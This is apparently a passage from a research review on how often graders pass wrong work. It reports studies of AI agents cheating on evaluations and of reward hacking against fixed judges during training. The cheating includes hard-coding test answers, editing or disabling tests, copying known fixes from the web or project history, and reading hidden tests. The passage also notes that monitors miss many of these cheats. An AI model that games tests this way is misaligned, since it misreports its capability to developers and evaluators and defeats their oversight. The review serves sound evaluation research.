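Reviewers agree more when they judge patches against the same list of requirements. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google with 52 patches that had passed a test for the bug they were meant to fix. Three engineers each wrote their own list of requirements for every bug and judged the patches against it. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three new reviewers who shared one carefully written list per bug reached 0.66.

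An engineer who judged the same patches twice, once with each of two lists, agreed only moderately with their own first verdicts (0.35 to 0.49). So the low agreement came largely from different ideas of what a valid fix was, and less from differences in how careful the engineers were.

Reviewers still disagreed when they shared the same requirements. In a larger set of 115 passing patches, three reviewers all agreed on 81. Of the other 34, 15 were disputed because someone had overlooked a requirement, 9 because of unnecessary changes, 8 because the requirements were unclear, and only 2 over whether the code worked.

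After discussion, the reviewers judged 71 of the 115 patches invalid, including 25 of the 34 disputed ones. Discarding disputed cases can make a grader look much better than it is. Shi and colleagues also had a model judge grade the patches using the same requirements, and its FPR can be calculated from their counts.

| Patches | Invalid | Passed by the model judge | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 46 | 8 | 17% |
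| Disputed | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| All | 71 | 22 | 31% |

Leaving out the disputed patches would nearly halve the measured FPR. If stronger models produce more borderline work, as their near misses suggest, a study that keeps only unanimous verdicts would discard more of those models' mistakes and could hide a rise in the FPR. It is safer to keep the disputed cases and report both figures, as Shi and colleagues do for their judge's accuracy.

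### When reviewers agree but are wrong

Agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10% of their 5,062 proofs, and the two agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader makes mistakes at the same rate e, independently of the other, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of 5%. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so the mistakes weren't evenly split between good and bad proofs. If overlooked errors were the only kind of mistake, and about 57% of the double-graded proofs were flawed (as in the whole collection), each grader would have missed around 9% of the flawed ones.

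Even this figure may be too low, because it assumes that the two graders miss errors independently. If an error is so subtle that almost everyone misses it, the two graders will usually agree, and the calculation won't count it. These errors matter most here because stronger models are thought to make more of them.

Merged code provides some direct evidence that people approve work that doesn't do what it is meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. When measured, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 either gave no significant gain or made the software slower. The tests that came with the fixes were little help to reviewers, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code.

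METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If c is the share of passing patches that are good, and maintainers accept a share t of the good ones and w of the bad ones, then they accept t·c + w·(1 − c) of all passing patches. METR divides that accepted share by 0.68, its value for t, which gives c only if w is zero. With 39% of passing patches accepted, the adjustment makes 57% of them good. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, only 50% were good.

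A constant w would affect the overall level more than the trend. A w that rises with capability would be a more serious problem. Suppose reviewers accept 39% of the passing patches from both a weak and a strong model, but accept 10% of the weak model's bad patches and 30% of the strong model's. Then half of the weak model's passing patches are good, compared with only 24% of the strong model's, even though the review results are identical. This is plausible, because some experiments have found that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

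METR's data provide little information about w for patches that pass the tests but contain bugs. The maintainers accepted almost none of the patches that had failed the tests, but those contained mistakes that even the tests could catch. To measure w properly, researchers could mix in patches from both weak and strong models that pass the tests but contain known bugs, just as METR mixed in human patches known to be good.

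## Cheating on tests in benchmark runs

Most of the wrong work described so far passed because a test or a reviewer overlooked a mistake. A model can also pass by exploiting the check itself, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators have implemented it. Because this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule, and copying a published solution is cheating even if the copied code is correct.

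Some studies report how often models try to cheat, while others report how often an attempt passes or how far it moves the score. The figures are related:

points added = (share of runs with an attempt) × (share of attempts that pass) × (share of those passes on tasks the model would otherwise have failed).

The last factor is needed because a model gains nothing by copying an answer it could have worked out.

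In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The agents could read and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back the rest. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers in 3 runs. In another 30, it wrote a partial solution, such as one that solves small cases and guesses the rest.

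Some kind of shortcut appeared in 23% of runs, but only 7 of the 33 shortcuts passed the visible tests, adding at most 4.8 points to the score. Three of the seven also passed the stricter held-out tests, adding up to 2.1 points to that score. Gabor and colleagues count only hard-coding and tampering with the tests as cheating. By that definition, there were three attempts, and the one that succeeded added 0.7 points.

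### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests no model can pass honestly. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. The researchers told them to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed one.

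The true success rate on these tasks is zero, so every pass is a false positive, and the pass rate equals both the false positive rate and the score inflation. GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some of the one-off passes may come from misunderstandings, though the grader still passed wrong code. Reports of software problems are often vague, and an agent could take the altered test as a clarification. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified its code as necessary for compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading.

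Among the eight models tested, those with higher scores on the original benchmarks generally cheated more. The Claude models were an exception. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated 70% of the time, while the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated 54% and 48% of the time.

To pass an impossible test, a model must try to cheat and succeed, so a failed attempt affects the pass rate the same way as no attempt. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that on hard tasks an agent may need longer to understand the code, even to find a shortcut. Part of the rise in pass rates with capability may therefore come from attempts succeeding more often rather than from more attempts.

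The instructions can also change which model cheats more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told simply to implement the function and leave the tests alone. With the strict instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's only to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, again with the strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, slightly more than o3 at 49%. Giving the agents a way to hand a faulty task to a human cut those rates to 9% and 12%, but it reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

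These figures don't measure the FPR of an ordinary SWE-bench run, in which agents don't see the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, although the agents also did worse on the original tasks. The results are more relevant to settings where an agent can see its tests and keep trying. On average, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

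### Can a fixed benchmark show a fall in cheating?

Gabor and colleagues compared models by release date and found no significant trend in cheating overall. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer, more capable ones cheated less often. But Gabor and colleagues warn that their benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

To see how, suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can solve and cheats on a share h of the others. Its cheating rate over the whole benchmark is

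h·(1 − p).

If h is 20%, a model that solves 30% of the tasks cheats in 14% of its runs, and one that solves 80% cheats in 4%. The stronger model cheats less often even though both models respond in the same way to a task they can't solve. If it solved only 30% of the tasks on a harder benchmark, it would also cheat in 14% of its runs.

Results for two of the agents in EvilGenie fit this pattern. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests and uses the narrower definition of cheating.

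| | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Codex (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved properly | 61 | 112 |
| Not solved properly | 84 | 33 |
| Runs with cheating | 3 | 1 |
| Cheating as a share of all runs | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Cheating as a share of unsolved problems | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Claude Code cheated three times as often as the other agent per run, but almost equally often per unsolved problem. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of denominator, though four cases in total are too few to establish that the two agents are alike.

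The other nine problems had faulty tests, which either rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, and all four passed the visible tests. It did this on only one of the 145 sound problems, so a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it can't pass honestly.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty directly. They planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a file containing the solution, and used a program to record whenever a model used one. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times each. For most models and games, the model took shortcuts more often as the game got harder.

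Raising the difficulty had different effects in this experiment and in ImpossibleBench, which could explain why ImpossibleBench seems to show the opposite result, with more cheating on easier tasks. Roth and colleagues made the tasks harder to solve honestly and left the shortcuts unchanged. The impossible tasks couldn't be solved honestly at any difficulty, and making them harder mainly made the shortcut harder to carry out. Both results make sense if models cheat most when they can't solve a task but can still find a way around it. A more capable model would then have fewer reasons to cheat on a given benchmark, but it would be better able to cheat on the tasks it still fails.

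A fixed benchmark can therefore show a real fall in cheating only if researchers measure cheating as a share of the tasks a model fails, and only while the model still fails enough of them. A model that solves 95% of 145 problems fails only about seven. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because they stay unsolvable as models improve. The newer Claude models also cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on impossible tasks, so easier tasks can't fully explain the downward trend among Anthropic's models in EvilGenie.

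Differences in how often models take shortcuts don't closely follow capability. Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on 21 games, and their average shortcut rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between the shortcut rate and capability, measured as the share of games won without a shortcut, is about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B. This measure is slightly unreliable, because a model that takes shortcuts in the hardest games is measured mostly on easier ones. In eight other settings, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models exploited flaws in their tasks, Grok 4 most often.

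### What evaluators find in ordinary runs

Researchers designed these experiments to tempt models into cheating. CAISI instead searched records of evaluations it had already run for other purposes. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman report how many runs succeeded through cheating and describe the figures as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of runs |
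|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Averages across models can hide large differences. All the cases in the third row came from one model, o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks this way and so gained at most 1 percentage point. GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had none.

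Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded, so cheating attempts can be common on a benchmark whose scores they barely affect. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzles, but no guess was right. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

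NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. CAISI's own cases are mixed, and capability seems to matter most when a loophole is hard to exploit. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, found Cybench answers online, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. But on CVE-Bench even GPT-4o could crash the server, and more than one model used the loopholes in several tasks.

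METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that the rate of cheating depended heavily on the tasks. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and it cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

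Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed. METR excluded the successful ones it found from its published scores, so only cheating it missed could have inflated those scores. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but it hadn't measured this.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of o3's behavior. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat on one of the tasks made almost no difference, whereas instructions had a large effect on GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project posted on the forum LessWrong, also found cheating in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but adding an instruction that described more of the situation reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs. That project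 had very few runs and relied on a model judge to identify cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared how often newer models attempt to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, and attacking anything outside that system counts as cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and concludes that the way developers train a model has a substantial effect. With about 475 runs per model, chance could explain the differences among the three GPT models.

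These are attempts, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge none has inflated its published results, because people review the runs by hand. But if stronger models' attempts are harder to detect, the measured rate could stay flat while the true rate rises. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of a weaker model's attempts and 40% of a stronger model's. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, the measured rate will be 6% for both.

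Monitors miss many cheats. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in runs known to involve it because they had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench ones. ImpossibleBench and the planted shortcuts in the text games don't depend on a monitor, so they are better evidence about trends, even if the tasks are more artificial.

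### When a score depends on how cheating counts

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is measured by how long the task takes a human, not by how long the model can keep running.

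METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model accessed hidden tests or code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
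| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities, and the highest is far above the range it trusts its tasks to measure. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, and the horizon is the length at which the odds are even. Suppose the factor is 1.5. If the model succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks, the odds are 2 to 3, and the horizon is 8 hours. A success rate of 60% puts the horizon at 32 hours, and a rate of just under 84% puts it at 256 hours. Slightly more than doubling the success rate on the long tasks, from 40% to 84%, therefore multiplies the horizon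 by 32. This means cheating on a few long tasks can greatly increase the time horizon, even if it adds only a few points to an ordinary score.

Counting every cheating run as a failure may also be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If METR had caught all the cheating, the model's time horizon without cheating would probably lie between the lowest and highest estimates. Any cheating METR missed would make the lowest estimate too high.

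The result doesn't show that cheating rises with capability. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.4. METR notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

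### Copied fixes

The sharpest reported rise in cheating across generations of a model comes from Cursor, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding tool and its own AI models. Cursor's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, copied the known fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history. Cursor used an AI agent it had built to judge which fixes were copied and where they came from.

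When Cursor sealed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copied fixes had accounted for 63% of the original score, or about 55 points, but the model seems to have been able to solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without copying. The 63% figure therefore overstates the inflation, which was about 14 points.

Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. If we take the score in the sealed environment as the true success rate, we can calculate the last two columns from the other scores.

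| Model (effort setting) | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop | False share of passes | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 4% | 13% |
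| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 10% | 27% |

Here the FPR is the share of tasks the model couldn't solve in the sealed environment but passed in the open one. For the three Claude models, all three measures rise together. This is unusual because inflation normally shrinks when a model is already right about 80% of the time. Inflation can grow here because a copied fix passes almost any test, so the FPR can jump as soon as a model starts looking for one.

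But capability alone doesn't explain the jump. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 4.8 loses 5.2 points when Cursor seals the environment, even though its sealed score of 74.4% is slightly below that of Opus 4.6 at its highest setting. Cursor's own model has the lowest sealed score in the table and the second-largest drop. Among the GPT models, the drop doesn't grow from one version to the next. This fits AISI's conclusion that training matters as well as capability.

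There are other reasons for caution. Sealing the environment may also block legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, although Opus 4.6's score barely fell. The size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. Cursor also used older copies of the tasks, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later fixes from the stored history. Cursor has a reason to emphasize the flaws in public benchmarks, since its post recommends non-public ones, including its own, but the post also reports that Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points.

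### How much cheating the benchmarks would allow

Scores could be far more inflated than they are now if models exploited every weakness available to them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an AI tool that searches a benchmark for such weaknesses and then tries to use them to get the highest possible score. It can use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a normal run. In ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, it found 219 flaws, and it got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

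For a model that exploited these flaws fully, the FPR would be close to 100%. CAISI's figures of 0.1% to 4.8% of runs suggest that the models it tested came nowhere near that. But the benchmarks themselves did little to keep the rate low. Their scores depended on models not looking for the flaws, or not finding them. A model that found and used them could gain a lot, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did. Its developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history.

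Many of the flaws can be fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired four of the better-designed benchmarks, reducing the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding evaluations fully offline, and suggests automatically failing runs that break the rules where cheating is common.

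Such repairs can change which model comes out ahead. NIST's *Background* notes that a loophole effectively penalizes models that keep to the intent of the task. In Cursor's open environment, Composer 2.5 scored about 3 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, but more than 4 points less in the sealed one.

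## Training a model against a fixed judge

The results from AISI and Cursor suggest that a model's training, as well as its capability, affects how often it gets wrong work past a grader. The two are hard to separate in released models, because a newer model is often more capable and has had more training against graders. Researchers can separate them by training a model against a fixed judge and tracking the judge's verdicts and the model's true success rate. If the judge's FPR rises while the true success rate stays flat, greater capability can't be the cause.

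These experiments use reinforcement learning. At each step the model answers a problem several times, the judge scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives a wrong answer a high score, the model becomes more likely to write similar answers. Moya and colleagues show that this effect can reinforce itself. As wrong answers make up a larger share of the answers the judge passes, training pushes the model toward them more strongly, unless learning to write correct answers also makes wrong ones less likely.

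### More passes, but not more correct answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The judges saw no reference answers, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang trained the smaller model against seven judges and the larger one against five, and ran each pairing two to four times.

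The judge accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. But accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over the runs, never rose more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings. A change that small could easily be due to chance. The table shows five of the pairings, with score inflation calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Judge | Accepted, before → after | Correct, before → after | Score inflation, before → after |
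|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 29 → 98 points |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 24 → 66 points |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 14 → 25 points |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 8 → 31 points |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 5 → 17 points |

The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary ones. In one case, the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge passed the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the benchmark, the models had set the problem up wrongly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread the question in 28. The models made mistakes like these before training too, and the judges passed some of them.

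Accuracy might have stayed flat because the models were too small or the training too short. To check, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge does seem to be the reason its accuracy had stayed flat. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward.

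Measured accuracy also depends on how a researcher draws the model's answers. The accuracies above come from the model's most likely answer to each problem. When the model instead picked its words partly at random, as it did during training, its accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 3B judge, for example, the 1.5B model gained 23 points on these sampled answers in 50 steps but only about 3.5 on its most likely answers, because it had mostly learned to give its preferred answer more consistently. The same thing happened in the runs that used true answers as the reward, so it isn't a sign of exploiting the judge. However, someone who looked only at sampled answers could mistake it for better problem-solving.

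### The larger model's mistakes before and after training

Wang also measured each judge's false positive rate before training, setting the pass mark separately for each pairing of judge and model so that 80% of the model's correct answers passed. Four judges graded both models.

| Judge | 0.5B model, before | 1.5B model, before | 0.5B model, after | 1.5B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 55.5% | 99% | 98% |
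| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 35.9% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 21.8% | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 53.9% | 91% | 91% |

Before training, all four judges had a higher FPR on the larger model's answers than on the smaller model's, by 6 to 11 points, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' grid. The judges passed the same share of correct answers from both models, so they were worse at telling the larger model's right answers from its wrong ones, not just more lenient toward it.

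This comparison covers only two models, both from the same family as three of the judges. The larger model also fails fewer problems, and the problems it fails are probably harder, so a change in the mix of tasks may explain some of the difference.

By contrast, all four judges inflated the larger model's score by fewer points than the smaller model's, both before and after training, because the larger model gave fewer wrong answers for them to pass and more correct answers for them to reject.

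Training against the judge raised its FPR much more than using a larger model did. The 3B judge's FPR rose by 9 points when the model grew from 0.5B to 1.5B, and by about 60 when the 0.5B model was trained against that judge. Some of that larger increase may come from the more consistent answers described above. Wang calculated these rates from sampled answers, and a model that samples less randomly probably makes fewer careless mistakes that are easy to catch.

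After training, the larger model no longer had a consistently higher FPR. Its FPR was clearly higher only with the 7B judge, and marking errors explain much of that difference. The program that marked the answers sometimes took the last number in the response as the final answer, so it took "240 oysters in 2 hours" to be 2. Of 50 answers from each model that the 7B judge accepted but the program marked wrong, 12 of the larger model's were actually correct, compared with 2 of the smaller model's. Correcting for these errors lowers the larger model's FPR from 54% to roughly 50%.

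To compare pairings that start from different FPRs, Wang calculates how much of the possible increase has happened:

F = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. F is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge now passes every wrong answer. On 324 problems that both models had always got wrong before training, F ended at 0.98 for both models with the 1.5B judge. It ended at 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.66 for the larger one with the 3B judge, and at 0.37 and 0.34 with the 7B judge. So the larger model didn't exploit these judges more, even on the same problems.

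### Do larger models exploit a judge more?

Researchers had asked this about an older kind of judge, the reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer and scores each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters because human ratings are expensive. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers it scored higher, then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller models.

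The smaller reward model's score kept going up, but the large one's score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. Under reinforcement learning, the large reward model's score closely followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger judges had a smaller β and about the same α, so a model could train further against them before its quality fell.

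Gao and colleagues also compared trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. The gap between the two reward models' scores, which is the nearest equivalent to score inflation here, was also almost the same.

The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a judge. Later researchers have still relied on the comparison. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, cites it as a reason for experimenting on a model with only 410 million parameters. Wang says the finding contradicted other internal results, but the footnote in question is about how much data reward models need.

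*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears with training methods that don't use a separate reward model. The evidence on model size is less settled. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a fixed judge choosing the better of two. Ratings from a separate 32B judge peaked near step 130 for the 8B model, near step 320 for the 4B model, and near the end of training for the smaller models.

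Larger models may therefore exploit a judge sooner, or they may just learn everything faster. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, who measured how far the model had moved from its starting point instead of counting training steps.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked its decisions.

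Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. For the 7B model, this share rose from 39% to 65%. For the 14B and 32B models, it also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

This is a share of new credits, so it is closer to the false share of passes than to the FPR. The overall scores are more informative about model size. GPT-4o-mini gave all three models similar final scores, but the stronger judges gave the larger models higher scores, so GPT-4o-mini's scores were less inflated for the larger models.

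The larger models' false positive rate (FPR) was probably lower too. Suppose GPT-4o-mini credits two models with meeting 70 of 100 criteria each, and never misses a criterion that is truly met. If the smaller model meets 30, GPT-4o-mini has wrongly credited 40 of the 70 unmet criteria, or 57%. If the larger model meets 40, it has wrongly credited 30 of 60, or 50%.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model size only once, and the three stronger models may share some of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Still, neither their study nor Wang's suggests that larger models end up exploiting a judge more. This may not hold generally, because in Pan and colleagues' older experiments, larger agents did worse on the true reward in five of nine cases.

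### Whether the mistakes fool other judges

If a model learns to fool only the judge used in its training, its scores from other graders may not be affected. The problem is more serious for benchmarks if judges not used in training pass the same mistakes.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026, not the Zhou who led the grid study) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K with their reasoning suppressed, using their own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. After training, at least 74 of the 80 wrong answers in every 100 passed, so the FPR was at least 92.5%, up from a minimum of 65% before training. A strict panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

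Wang found less carryover when Llama 3.2 3B re-graded mistakes that had fooled the Qwen judges. Mistakes that had fooled the 1.5B judge were little or no more likely to fool Llama than the models' original mistakes. Mistakes that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges carried over in part, with F between 0.07 and 0.36, though some that fooled the 7B judge were actually correct answers marked wrong. Mistakes that get past a better judge may be more convincing in general, but this was a small test with one outside judge.

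### Why some judges hold up better

In Wang's experiment, better judges were harder to exploit. He measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and final F was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also harder to exploit. But judges of similar size varied a lot between families. With the 0.5B model, F ended at 0.37 for the Qwen 7B judge, 0.67 for the Llama 8B judge and 0.85 for the OLMo-2 7B judge.

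Wang tested the alternative view that what matters is how far the judge is ahead of the model it grades, using two comparisons chosen before running any experiments with the 3B judge. In one, the 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, so on this view F should have taken at least as long to reach one half with the 3B judge. Instead, it took about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. The other comparison went the same way, at 19 and 37 steps.

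These comparisons count against the idea that the gap alone determines the pace. But with only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the model's 61%. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the model.

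Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to that case with much more capable models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model soon became better than the judge at solving the problems. The reward then kept rising while accuracy fell, and this happened faster with an even weaker judge. But a weaker judge is also further behind the model, so this result fits either explanation.

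A stronger judge helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment too. They repeated the 7B model's training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, it agreed with the three stronger models on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. The share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

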